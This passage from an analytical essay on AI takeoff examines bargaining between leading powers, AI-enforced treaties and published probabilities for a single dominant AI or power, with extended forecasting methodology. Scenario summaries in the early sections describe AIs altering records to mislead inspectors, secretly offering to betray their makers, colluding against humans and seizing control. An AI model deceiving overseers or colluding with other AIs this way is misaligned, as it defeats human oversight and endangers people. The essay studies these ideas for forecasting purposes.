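Next year the leader will have superintelligence and a 95% chance of winning a war. War would then be worth only 0.05 × $900 − $20 = $25 to the follower, so the leader would have no reason to give it more than that over the remaining nine years. Even if the leader offers all $100 this year, the follower can expect only $125 in total, so it attacks now. Both would prefer to split the $1,000 evenly, but nobody can make the leader honor that split once it is strong.

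If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 55% next year, war would still be worth $385 to the follower then. The follower could also get up to $100 this year, so waiting could be worth $485, slightly more than attacking now. Slower progress can therefore make peace possible without any more trust. This is an argument for the plan that Kokotajlo and his colleague Larsen published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they recommend a deal among all major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

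A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the $100, attacking is worth $60, and each side would need at least that much to hold back. Together they would need at least $120, but there is only $100 to divide.

### Whether AIs could make better promises

AIs might be able to show one another things that people can't, such as their own code. But a developer that showed a rival its model's weights would give the model away, and the rival still couldn't be sure that the same model was running elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that examine a data centre and report only whether it complies with an agreement.

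The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario shows how inspection might fail. The government has two AIs, Agent-4 and Elara-3, investigate each other for dangerous aims. Agent-4 has already altered its records and draws attention to suspicious behaviour by Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous.

To make promises enforceable, *AI 2027* proposes that two countries' AIs design a third one, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce their agreement. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own computing infrastructure as well as all of the other side's. Once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, it can also search for hidden data centres.

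This could solve Fearon's second problem, but only if the AIs can give their successor the goals they intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for superintelligence. Each side would also have to check that the other hadn't built a secret loyalty into the design. The early stages would be dangerous too, because most of the old chips would still be running.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs both have their own aims and agree to cooperate against humans. They present a new AI, Consensus-1, as a peace treaty, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the American AI serves its makers, while the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China. The American side gets most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest.

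The 2026 scenario ends with a similar deal among three AIs. Agent-4 has spread to more than a dozen countries and allied with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI. They estimate a 10% chance of taking over the world by force. Instead they bargain with Elara-3, which serves the United States. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each. Enforcing the deal requires new chips and means shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months while factories make them.

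Elara-3's share looks low by Fearon's formula. If it would win a war 90% of the time, it should accept a 25% share only if it thinks its losses from a war would equal at least 65% of everything at stake. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts the low share because it hates death and destruction and would rather take less than risk losing everything. A less cautious AI would demand more, and the deal might fall through.

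Neither scenario is evidence that real AIs would bargain this way. Steven, the 2026 scenario's main author, took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after running into problems with other endings, so the two scenarios don't support the idea independently. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have broken out.

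*AI 2027 Response* calls the cooperation between the American and Chinese AIs implausible because one is much stronger than the other. In Fearon's model, unequal strength changes the terms of a deal but doesn't prevent a deal. The objection is more serious if the stronger AI is improving so quickly that it could soon take everything without a deal.

### Whether a bargain leaves one power or several

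A binding bargain can count as unipolar or multipolar, depending on the definition and on what enforces it.

| Definition | AIs keep the deal because they can hurt each other | Consensus-1 enforces the deal and nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Brian: do the AIs' values differ? | Multipolar | Multipolar, unless the enforcer counts as a government with one pole |
| Kokotajlo: is serious conflict a real possibility? | Multipolar if the deal could collapse | Unipolar |
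| Strict: can any rival stop the strongest party? | Multipolar | Unipolar |
| Bostrom: is there a single decision-making agency at the top? | Not a singleton | A singleton |

Forecasters who expect AIs to bargain well should give more weight to a unipolar outcome in which no AI ever had a decisive lead.

### A leader that holds back

A leader might be able to dominate but choose not to. That world is already unipolar in the strict sense, because nobody could stop the leader if it changed its mind. It becomes multipolar again only if the leader gives up some of its power or lets others catch up.

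Rivals might attack the leader before it became strong enough to dominate them, unless they already believed it would show restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that better lie detectors could show whether political leaders mean to keep their treaties, and that an AI could refuse to help its own country disempower others. But the country that trained the AI might be able to retrain it, so rivals would need a way to check that it hadn't. In the 2026 scenario, the United States gives its closest allies votes on decisions that could bring it a decisive advantage, but it gives no vote to China, which therefore has little reason to feel safer.

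Division inside the leading project can also restrain it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some executives and officials fantasise about using the AI to take over, but they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. They also agree that every member of the project's governing committee can read the others' conversations with the AI. This protects them from one another but doesn't stop the committee as a whole from dominating everyone else.

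A developer that slows down for safety can lose its lead. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which makes AI research 70 times faster, with a safer system that makes it only 20 times faster, and its Chinese rival catches up. OpenBrain regains the lead mainly because it has much more computing power. A leader without that advantage might permanently lose its chance to dominate.

### A lasting balance among many AIs

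In a January 2026 post, the AI researcher Beren argues that rivals may not need to do any of this, because a single winner may never emerge. There could instead be a few competing AIs or a large population of them. To pull away, one AI must improve itself many times before the next one catches up. Training a successor now takes three to six months, so a leader that is six months ahead gets only one or two rounds of improvement. Beren also points out that current AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, far slower than the processor speeds that early theorists had in mind.

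Beren thinks each improvement will probably make the next one harder to find, because developers have had to keep multiplying their resources to get steady gains. More chips and electricity also take months or years to arrive. Using a lead takes time too. An AI might prepare a biological attack in weeks or months, but gaining control through elections or by buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long in a close race. Hacking looks quickest, and Beren suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at it.

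The acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 weakens part of this argument. Beren also allows that an AI might learn new skills while running, without a new training run. But the leading developers have stayed close together during this acceleration, which supports Beren's view that everyone may speed up at once.

A balance of power among AIs would give people more chances to correct their mistakes. If one AI had bad aims, others could contain it, provided that attacking wasn't much easier than defending. But Beren worries that competition would gradually favour AIs that put all their resources into growth over those that also use some to help people.

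The balance would also have to last a long time. If there were a 2% chance each year that the others could no longer restrain one party, or that they all merged under one authority, the balance would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. AIs that do research much faster than people might create many more opportunities for either outcome each year.

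## Published probabilities and what each refers to

Beren never gave a probability for a lasting balance. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren's post, observes that until recently most discussion assumed a single AI would control everything. Few people who assumed this published a probability.

Kokotajlo published one probability in 2019 and another in his 2021 comment. The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis included a unipolar takeoff in a long list of personal probability estimates, *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021). That entry became a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, titled *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores its members for accuracy, have answered *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) and a narrower question about companies, *Five years after AGI, will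 a single AI company dominate* (2024). *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a 2025 forum post, estimates how a contest between countries would end.

| Source | Date | Figure | Event | Condition | Reasoning given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2005 | "More likely true than not" | Earth-originating life eventually forms a singleton | None | Societies have grown larger and more organised, and new technology may help |
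| Kokotajlo | 2019 | Above 30% | One AI project, or one AI, is able to gain a decisive strategic advantage | Progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times faster | A 30-year lead would have been enough in the past, and a project could keep an equivalent one |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Above 50%, below 90% | One AI or copy-clan is sufficiently ahead, or the leading AIs are alike enough to cooperate | None | Takeoff speed and homogeneity |
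| Anthis | 2021 to 2024 | 65%, then 70%, then 75% | Only one superintelligence exists until it is more powerful than any single government | None | Shorter timelines, for the two increases |
| Manifold | Open until 2300 | 64% | The same as for Anthis | None | None (a market price) |
| Metaculus | From 2023 | 50%, later 33% | The result is a singleton, not a multipolar world | Someone builds transformative AI | None (a group forecast) |
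| Metaculus | From 2024 | Between 3% and 7% | A single AI company dominates the world economy | Five years have passed since AGI | None (a group forecast) |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | 2025 | About 17% | One country gains a decisive advantage and uses it, without an existential catastrophe | None | Leaders will probably try, but trying is very dangerous |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly every mental task a person can, though definitions vary. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

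### Kokotajlo's two figures

Kokotajlo's 30% figure from 2019 is the chance that someone could take over, whether or not they do. He said he didn't expect a human group to conquer the world, but he worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might. He thought people with a well-aligned AI might hold back and use it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Someone who thinks such restraint is likely could accept his 30% and still think actual domination is much less likely.

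By early 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn the argument that a project could easily keep a lead of years while everyone sped up. One reader thought the flaw only changed how long a lead had to be. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage. But he thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get that far ahead. The 30% has therefore lost much of its support, and he gave no new number.

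The higher range he gave later in 2021 doesn't assume a gradual takeoff, and it includes worlds where the leading AIs are too alike to fight. He could therefore have lowered his 2019 figure and still given this range without contradicting himself.

Kokotajlo doesn't appear to have published a newer probability for either event. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he imagined one to five companies, each running its one to three smartest AIs as a million copies apiece. In that scenario, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Taken literally, his numbers range from one mind to fifteen, so they cover both unipolar and multipolar worlds.

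His scenarios don't supply a probability either. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that *AI 2027* was his team's best guess at each moment of the most likely continuation. A story written this way can be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of the full story is

0.7^10 ≈ 3%

### What Anthis is 75% sure of

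Anthis defines AGI as a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, and superintelligence as an AGI at least ten times smarter than that, conceding in a footnote that "times" is vague here. The credence rose to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, and Anthis attributes both increases to generally shorter timelines. Anthis mostly doesn't argue for the beliefs on the list.

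This event is in one way easier to achieve than a decisive strategic advantage, because an AI could be more powerful than the American government and still lose to the United States, China and Europe together. It is also harder in another way, because the first superintelligence must become more powerful than every government before a second one appears, even if it could destroy the second a year later. Today's leading developers are weeks or months apart, so the first superintelligence might have very little time.

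Anthis's definition of superintelligence includes physical movement among its measures of intelligence, so an AI far beyond any human at hacking and research wouldn't qualify if it handled a robot badly. The leader could be the only superintelligence and still face rivals that were almost as dangerous. The definition also doesn't make clear whether a thousand copies of one model would count as one superintelligence or a thousand.

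Another entry on the list helps to show what the 75% implies. Anthis gives 70% to takeoff being slower than the midpoint between the "soft" and "hard" positions people held in 2021. The two credences overlap by at least

70% + 75% − 100% = 45%

So Anthis must think that even a slower takeoff has at least a 45/70 chance, or about 64%, of being unipolar. That is more than twice the minimum Kokotajlo gave for a gradual takeoff, although the two were estimating different events.

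A third entry contradicts the list's own record of changes. The entry gives a 77% probability that *less* than a year will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. The record gives 77% as the old probability of *at least* a year, and 67% as the new one. The difference matters because a jump of a few months would help explain why Anthis expects the first superintelligence to be alone, while a gap of several years would give rivals time to catch up.

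### A market that may never pay out

The Manifold price isn't an independent check on Anthis's estimate. The market's creator copied the wording from the list and decides the result by personal judgement, taking Anthis's clarifications into account. The creator wanted a question that Anthis would feel comfortable betting on, and Anthis did bet, on YES. Anthis therefore has a stake in the result and also influences how the question is interpreted.

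Its title also differs from its full question. The title refers to the superintelligence becoming a singleton, but the full question only requires it to become more powerful than any single government. A trader who read only the title would be pricing a much less likely event.

When a trader asked about races between AIs, Anthis explained that only the order of events matters. The answer is YES if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any government before a second one appears. The trader objected that several superintelligences might emerge with different specialities, none able to dominate. Anthis replied that a system has to be general to count, since otherwise today's narrow AIs would need special exceptions, but agreed that specialisation affects the odds.

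To settle the market, the creator would have to know when each of these events happened. Developers may keep their best models secret for months, and no standard measure compares the power of an AI with that of a government. If nobody has built a superintelligence when the market closes in 2300, the literal answer is NO, but the creator will no longer be alive to settle it and the website may not exist.

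Traders therefore have little reason to correct a bad price. If the price is 64% and a trader thinks the true chance is 40%, a bet on NO costs 36 and pays 100 if it wins, so by that estimate it is worth 60 on average, a gain of 67%. That would be about 5% a year if the market settled in ten years, but only 0.2% a year if it settled in 2300. The winnings are also in play money.

The possibility of a hostile takeover distorts the price further. Suppose traders believe that YES has a 64% chance, but that in half of those worlds nobody will be able to collect. A YES bet then pays in 32% of cases and a NO bet in 36%. Traders who cared only about winning would settle on a price of

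32 / (32 + 36) ≈ 47%

That is 17 points below what they actually believe.

Others bet on such questions because they expect the market's probability to change. In another long-running market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a user asked what the point of betting YES was. Someone answered that a trader might expect the *perceived* probability to rise. Such a trader can profit by selling before anyone learns the answer, but has to predict other traders' opinions instead of the future of AI.

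Only 18 people, including Anthis, had traded in the market on Anthis's question, so the price is best treated as a small poll of people who chose to take part.

### Forecasting panels and surveys

Metaculus comes closest to a forecasting panel on the question itself. Its group forecast for a singleton was 50% when 54 people had answered, with a range of 17% to 74%, and later fell to 33% with 59 forecasters. A median can be unstable when people disagree this much. If 27 people say 20% and 27 say 75%, the median is 47.5%, but five more people saying 20% would lower it to 20%. The fall may therefore reflect a few new or changed forecasts rather than a general change of mind.

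Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, so they have no funds tied up until the question resolves, which should happen in 2050. But they won't learn their scores until then either, and they would presumably never receive them if a hostile singleton took over.

Metaculus forecasters think it much less likely that an AI company will dominate. The forecast for a single company dominating the world economy five years after AGI was 7% with 32 forecasters, 3% with 58, and 6% later. The 7% was a median, and the mean was 14.1%, so some people gave far higher figures than most. On a related question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), 59 forecasters put the chance at 6%.

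These low figures are compatible with a 33% chance of a singleton, because the singleton could be a government, an international body or an AI that its maker no longer controls, and it could form more than five years after AGI. Forecasters also gave a 20% chance that the American government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029, in which case the company might not be the one to dominate.

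No expert survey appears to have asked for the overall chance of a unipolar outcome. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers how likely each of five scenarios was, supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. Participants gave this scenario and two others a combined probability of about 50%, given such a catastrophe.

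We can't use these answers to estimate the probability of a unipolar outcome. A researcher who gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe, and a quarter of that to the single-AI scenario, thinks the scenario is 5% likely. The same researcher might also give a 40% chance that one well-behaved AI or one country will dominate, but the survey would not record that. Its organisers acknowledged that the scenarios weren't clearly mutually exclusive, and wanted readers to treat the results of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* only as signposts.

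In a more recent poll, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*) asked forum readers whether multipolar worlds would compete away more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. One respondent, Dawn Drescher, mentioned "the multipolar world we're steering towards" but didn't say how likely it was.

Several of the best-known participants in the debate also seem not to have published a probability that a single party would dominate. Of these, Yudkowsky and Shulman took the idea more seriously than Hanson and Christiano did.

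Davidson and Houlden gave probabilities for how much an intelligence explosion would speed up progress. Several developers could go through one together, so these are not probabilities that one developer would dominate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* claims that a large enough intelligence explosion would effectively give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others quickly checked it. To get a probability from that claim, we would need to know how likely such an explosion is and how likely rivals are to act in time.

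### Why averaging the figures doesn't work

One person could hold very different probabilities for these events without any inconsistency. Suppose she gives 30% to someone being able to dominate during takeoff, and thinks that half the time they would do it. Her chance of domination during takeoff is 15%. If she also thinks that a singleton would eventually form in 60% of the remaining cases, her chance of an eventual singleton is

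15% + 0.60 × 85% = 66%

Her three answers are 30%, 15% and 66%. Their average, 37%, isn't her probability for any of the three events.

Bostrom was writing about the last of these. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. He thought that surveillance, reliable lie detection and better communication might continue this trend, and that a catastrophe might speed it up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He also saw opposing forces, such as cryptography, which could make central control harder. This process could take centuries. If many AIs kept one another in check for 200 years and then formed a world government, both Bostrom and someone who had expected a multipolar takeoff would be right.

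The estimates also differ in who the dominant party is. In his review, Kokotajlo imagined an AI taking over the company that built or bought it, and the company then taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". If the United States then dominated the world, observers might see a victory for one country, but Kokotajlo would see it as a victory for the AI.

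In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, that would probably be an existential catastrophe, because an AI had taken power from humanity. The post gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar one. Unipolar attempts avoid catastrophe a quarter of the time, and multipolar ones three quarters of the time:

Unipolar: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%

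Multipolar: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%

Existential catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58%

The difference arises because secret racing leaves less time for safety work. The inputs are judgements that are not based on data.

Other people would classify some of the "multipolar" outcomes differently. In one, the nuclear powers put all frontier AI development into a single, jointly inspected complex and build one superintelligence that serves them all, which sounds a lot like Bostrom's singleton. In another, a country gets a decisive advantage and then gives it up. That would still count as Kokotajlo's 2019 event, because he counted having the ability, whether or not it was used.

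The 58% for catastrophe makes the largest difference. The post notes that AIs might end up in either a unipolar or a multipolar arrangement after disempowering humanity, but it counts both as catastrophes. If a share u of those catastrophes left a single AI in charge, the total chance of power ending up with one party would be

1/6 + (7/12)u

The probability is 17% if u is 0, 46% if u is 0.5, and 75% if u is 1, meaning every catastrophe has a single winner. The post gives no value for u.

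## How an estimate is built and how far it can move

We can estimate the probability of a unipolar outcome by splitting the question into parts, giving each part a number and combining the numbers. The numbers in this example are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not anyone's estimates.

Call a takeoff fast if AI goes from doing most AI research to far exceeding human ability in under a year, and suppose this has a one in three chance. A sufficient lead is one that would let a single AI or copy-clan dominate. Suppose someone gets such a lead with probability 0.8 if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall chance of a sufficient lead is then

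1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.40

That is the first half of Kokotajlo's 2021 claim. The second half is that the leading AIs are alike enough to avoid serious conflict. If this has probability 0.3 when nobody has a sufficient lead, the chance of one or the other is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58

A leader dominates only if it uses its lead and succeeds. If that has probability 0.6, and we count only this route, the chance is

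0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24

The same beliefs therefore give 58%, 40% or 24%, depending on which event the question names.

The next table shows what happens if the chance of a fast takeoff rises to two in three and the other illustrative numbers stay the same.

| Event | Fast takeoff has a 1 in 3 chance | Fast takeoff has a 2 in 3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has a sufficient lead, or the leading AIs are alike enough | 58% | 72% |
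| Someone has a sufficient lead | 40% | 60% |
| A leader uses its lead and dominates | 24% | 36% |

The lower two figures rise by half, but the top one rises by only about a quarter, because some of the worlds that gain a leader already counted as worlds with similar AIs. If f is the chance of a fast takeoff, the top figure is

0.44 + 0.42f

The estimate is 44% if a fast takeoff is impossible and 86% if it is certain. It passes 50% once f, the probability of a fast takeoff, is above about 14%. Someone who accepted the other numbers could choose almost any value of f and still get an estimate within Kokotajlo's range.

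Raising the chance of a sufficient lead in a fast takeoff from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 3 percentage points to the overall chance of such a lead. Raising the chance in a slow takeoff from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 7, because a slow takeoff is twice as likely in the example. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast should therefore care more about whether a lead can last through a slow one.

### What "above 50% and below 90%" means

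Kokotajlo's two figures are the lower and upper bounds on a single probability. Someone whose estimate falls in that range would bet on the event at even odds but wouldn't stake $90 to win $10.

The range is not a confidence interval, which has a stated chance of containing the true value of an unknown quantity, such as a date. A forecaster might be 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive between 2028 and 2045, and we could later check the date. The range here is for the probability that an AI gets a sufficient lead, and we can't check it the same way because we can only observe whether an AI gets that lead, not measure the "true" probability that it would.

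We can't tell from Kokotajlo's comment whether he had a number in mind and reported it loosely or hadn't settled on one, so we shouldn't treat the midpoint, 70%, as his estimate.

Forecasts within the range would score very differently. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

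### How firmly someone holds a number

You also can't tell from a credence how easily new evidence would change it. *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* quotes a definition of this property, resilience, as how stable you expect your credence to be as new evidence comes in, and gives the example of a coin that nobody has tested.

Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every possible bias equally likely. Your credence in heads is 50%, but after three heads in a row it should be 80%. If you had already seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, three more heads would raise your credence only to 50.1%. Both credences start at 50%, but the first is much less resilient.

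Credences about takeoff seem closer to the untested coin. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rises from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The author calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so more thought alone might move them. The change multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The same multiplier would raise the illustrative chance of a fast takeoff from 33% to 55%, which would in turn raise the chance of a sufficient lead from 40% to 53%.

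Sometimes a forecast moves because someone improves the forecasting model, without any news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group later added the time developers need to retrain their AI models with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

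One of the forecasters suspected more omissions like this, and gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having to last at least six months. Another, Eli, put his own median for the arrival of a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the *AI 2027* model's estimate of December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

A more detailed model isn't necessarily more reliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research. In the AI Futures Model's fast scenarios, superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031, but those scenarios depend on AIs that fully automate coding and have better research judgement than people. The METR paper predicts extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines even without these abilities.

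Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general way to allow for such mistakes. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" uses the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a disaster as its test case. If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of error matters far more than the estimate.

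The effect is smaller for probabilities near the middle, but still noticeable. Suppose you think the worked example has a 70% chance of being a sound way to reason, and you would say 30% if you had to do without it. Your probability for the first event should then be

0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50

which is at the very bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

### Linked factors, long chains and missing routes

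The worked example accounts for one link between its factors by making a sufficient lead four times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. The chance of a fast takeoff with a sufficient lead is therefore 1/3 × 0.8, or 27%. Multiplying the overall chances of the two would ignore this link and give 1/3 × 0.40, or 13%.

The example ignores a second link. Rivals have less time to react in a fast takeoff, so a leader's attempt to dominate is probably more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance that a leader acts and succeeds is 0.75 in a fast takeoff and 0.3 in a slow one. The chance of domination is

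1/3 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24

exactly as before. But if a fast takeoff becomes twice as likely, the chance of domination rises to 42%, not 36%. An estimate that ignores a link can be right today and still move too little when the evidence changes.

Ignoring links does more damage in a long chain. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome needs four steps, gives each a 50% chance and multiplies them to get about 6%. But suppose the steps have a common cause. The forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI is the kind of technology that makes each step 90% likely, and an even chance that it makes each step only 10% likely. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all four is

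0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but the forecaster wrongly left the later probabilities at 50%. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82% chance, and the chance rises to 90% by the fourth. People often underestimate how much they would have learned from the earlier steps happening.

In a well-known 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to get a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of six factors by about 12% doubles their product, so small changes that would be hard to defend or dispute one by one can greatly change the answer.

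Carlsmith knew that long chains of premises can bias people, but he thought that compressing an argument into very few premises could also mislead, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. He called the product of his probabilities a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur without all of his premises being true.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many ways for something to happen. If ten independent routes to a unipolar outcome each get a 7% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total is 18%. Few people can reliably tell a 7% chance from a 2% chance in a case like this.

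The 24% in the worked example has a different problem, because it leaves routes out. A government might absorb every project, rivals might set up an enforcer that nobody can stop, or a balance of power might collapse years after takeoff. If these have a combined chance of 10% whenever no leader dominates, the chance of a unipolar outcome rises to

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.10 ≈ 0.32

### Few precedents and slow feedback

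Past races are little help in choosing the numbers. In three of Bostrom's six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, the gap was longer than a year. If we start by treating every possible frequency of such gaps as equally likely, those six cases let us say with 90% confidence only that the frequency is between about 23% and 77%. That range also assumes that a race between AI developers resembles those six.

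The choice of comparison cases can change a base rate considerably. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. The forecasts covered 21 plausible candidates each time, and in 5 of the 42 cases the country did so, a base rate of 12%. If they had covered all of the world's roughly 200 countries each time, the same five cases would have given a base rate of about 1%.

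Their results are only somewhat encouraging for long-range forecasting. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted new nuclear powers better than other participants did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, where lower is better. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on borders. Accuracy fell with time on both topics, and error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

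Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most worked through the nuclear questions in about an hour. AI changes much faster than national borders, so forecasts about takeoff will probably be less accurate than these results suggest.

Some shorter-term forecasts have already underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical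 Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

This is some reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but we can't use it to decide whose long-range views to believe, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

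Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Such a sceptic could accept the worked example's arithmetic and still give little weight to the result.

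Good feedback would help, but forecasts about who ends up in power may never get any. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many historical long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score. It also warns that even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if the agency measuring the outcome stops doing so. *Improving judgments of existential risk* focuses on one way around this, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. They can get scores within weeks, but if they all share a mistake, the method will reward them for repeating it.

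### What new evidence should change

A forecaster who can't wait for the outcome can still decide in advance how particular observations should change each number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) uses Bayes' rule in its odds form for this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

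Take the hypothesis that takeoff will be fast, with its illustrative one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October 2026. Suppose we want to know whether the figure will reach 90% by the middle of 2027. As a further illustration, suppose this has a 60% chance if takeoff will be fast and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If we see 90%, the new odds are

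1/2 × 3 = 3/2

The chance of a fast takeoff is now 60%. The chance of a sufficient lead rises from 40% to 56%, and the chance that a leader dominates from 24% to about 34%.

Missing the mark is evidence too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, so the odds fall to 1 to 4 and the chance of a fast takeoff to 20%. The chance of a sufficient lead drops to 32%. Before we know the result, we should expect to see 90% with probability 1/3, and the average of the two possible answers is

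1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 20% = 33%

which is where we started. A forecaster who confidently expects to raise a credence next year should raise it now.

If two observations are independent once we know whether takeoff will be fast, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two observations, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the chance of a fast takeoff to 82%. But if the second is another report of the same acceleration, the chance should stay at 60%, where the first observation put it.

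Kokotajlo faced a similar problem in 2026, when three methods of predicting the full automation of coding gave nearly the same date. The methods used the length of tasks AI can do, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Their agreement made him slightly more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

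In the third method, the measurement to watch is how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubles every three and a half months instead, full automation takes about 15 months. A year of good data could show which doubling time is closer, though it would be more useful for predicting when takeoff begins than how long it lasts.

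Other observations affect other factors. The likelihood ratios in this table are also illustrative, and each row changes one factor in the original example and keeps the rest the same.

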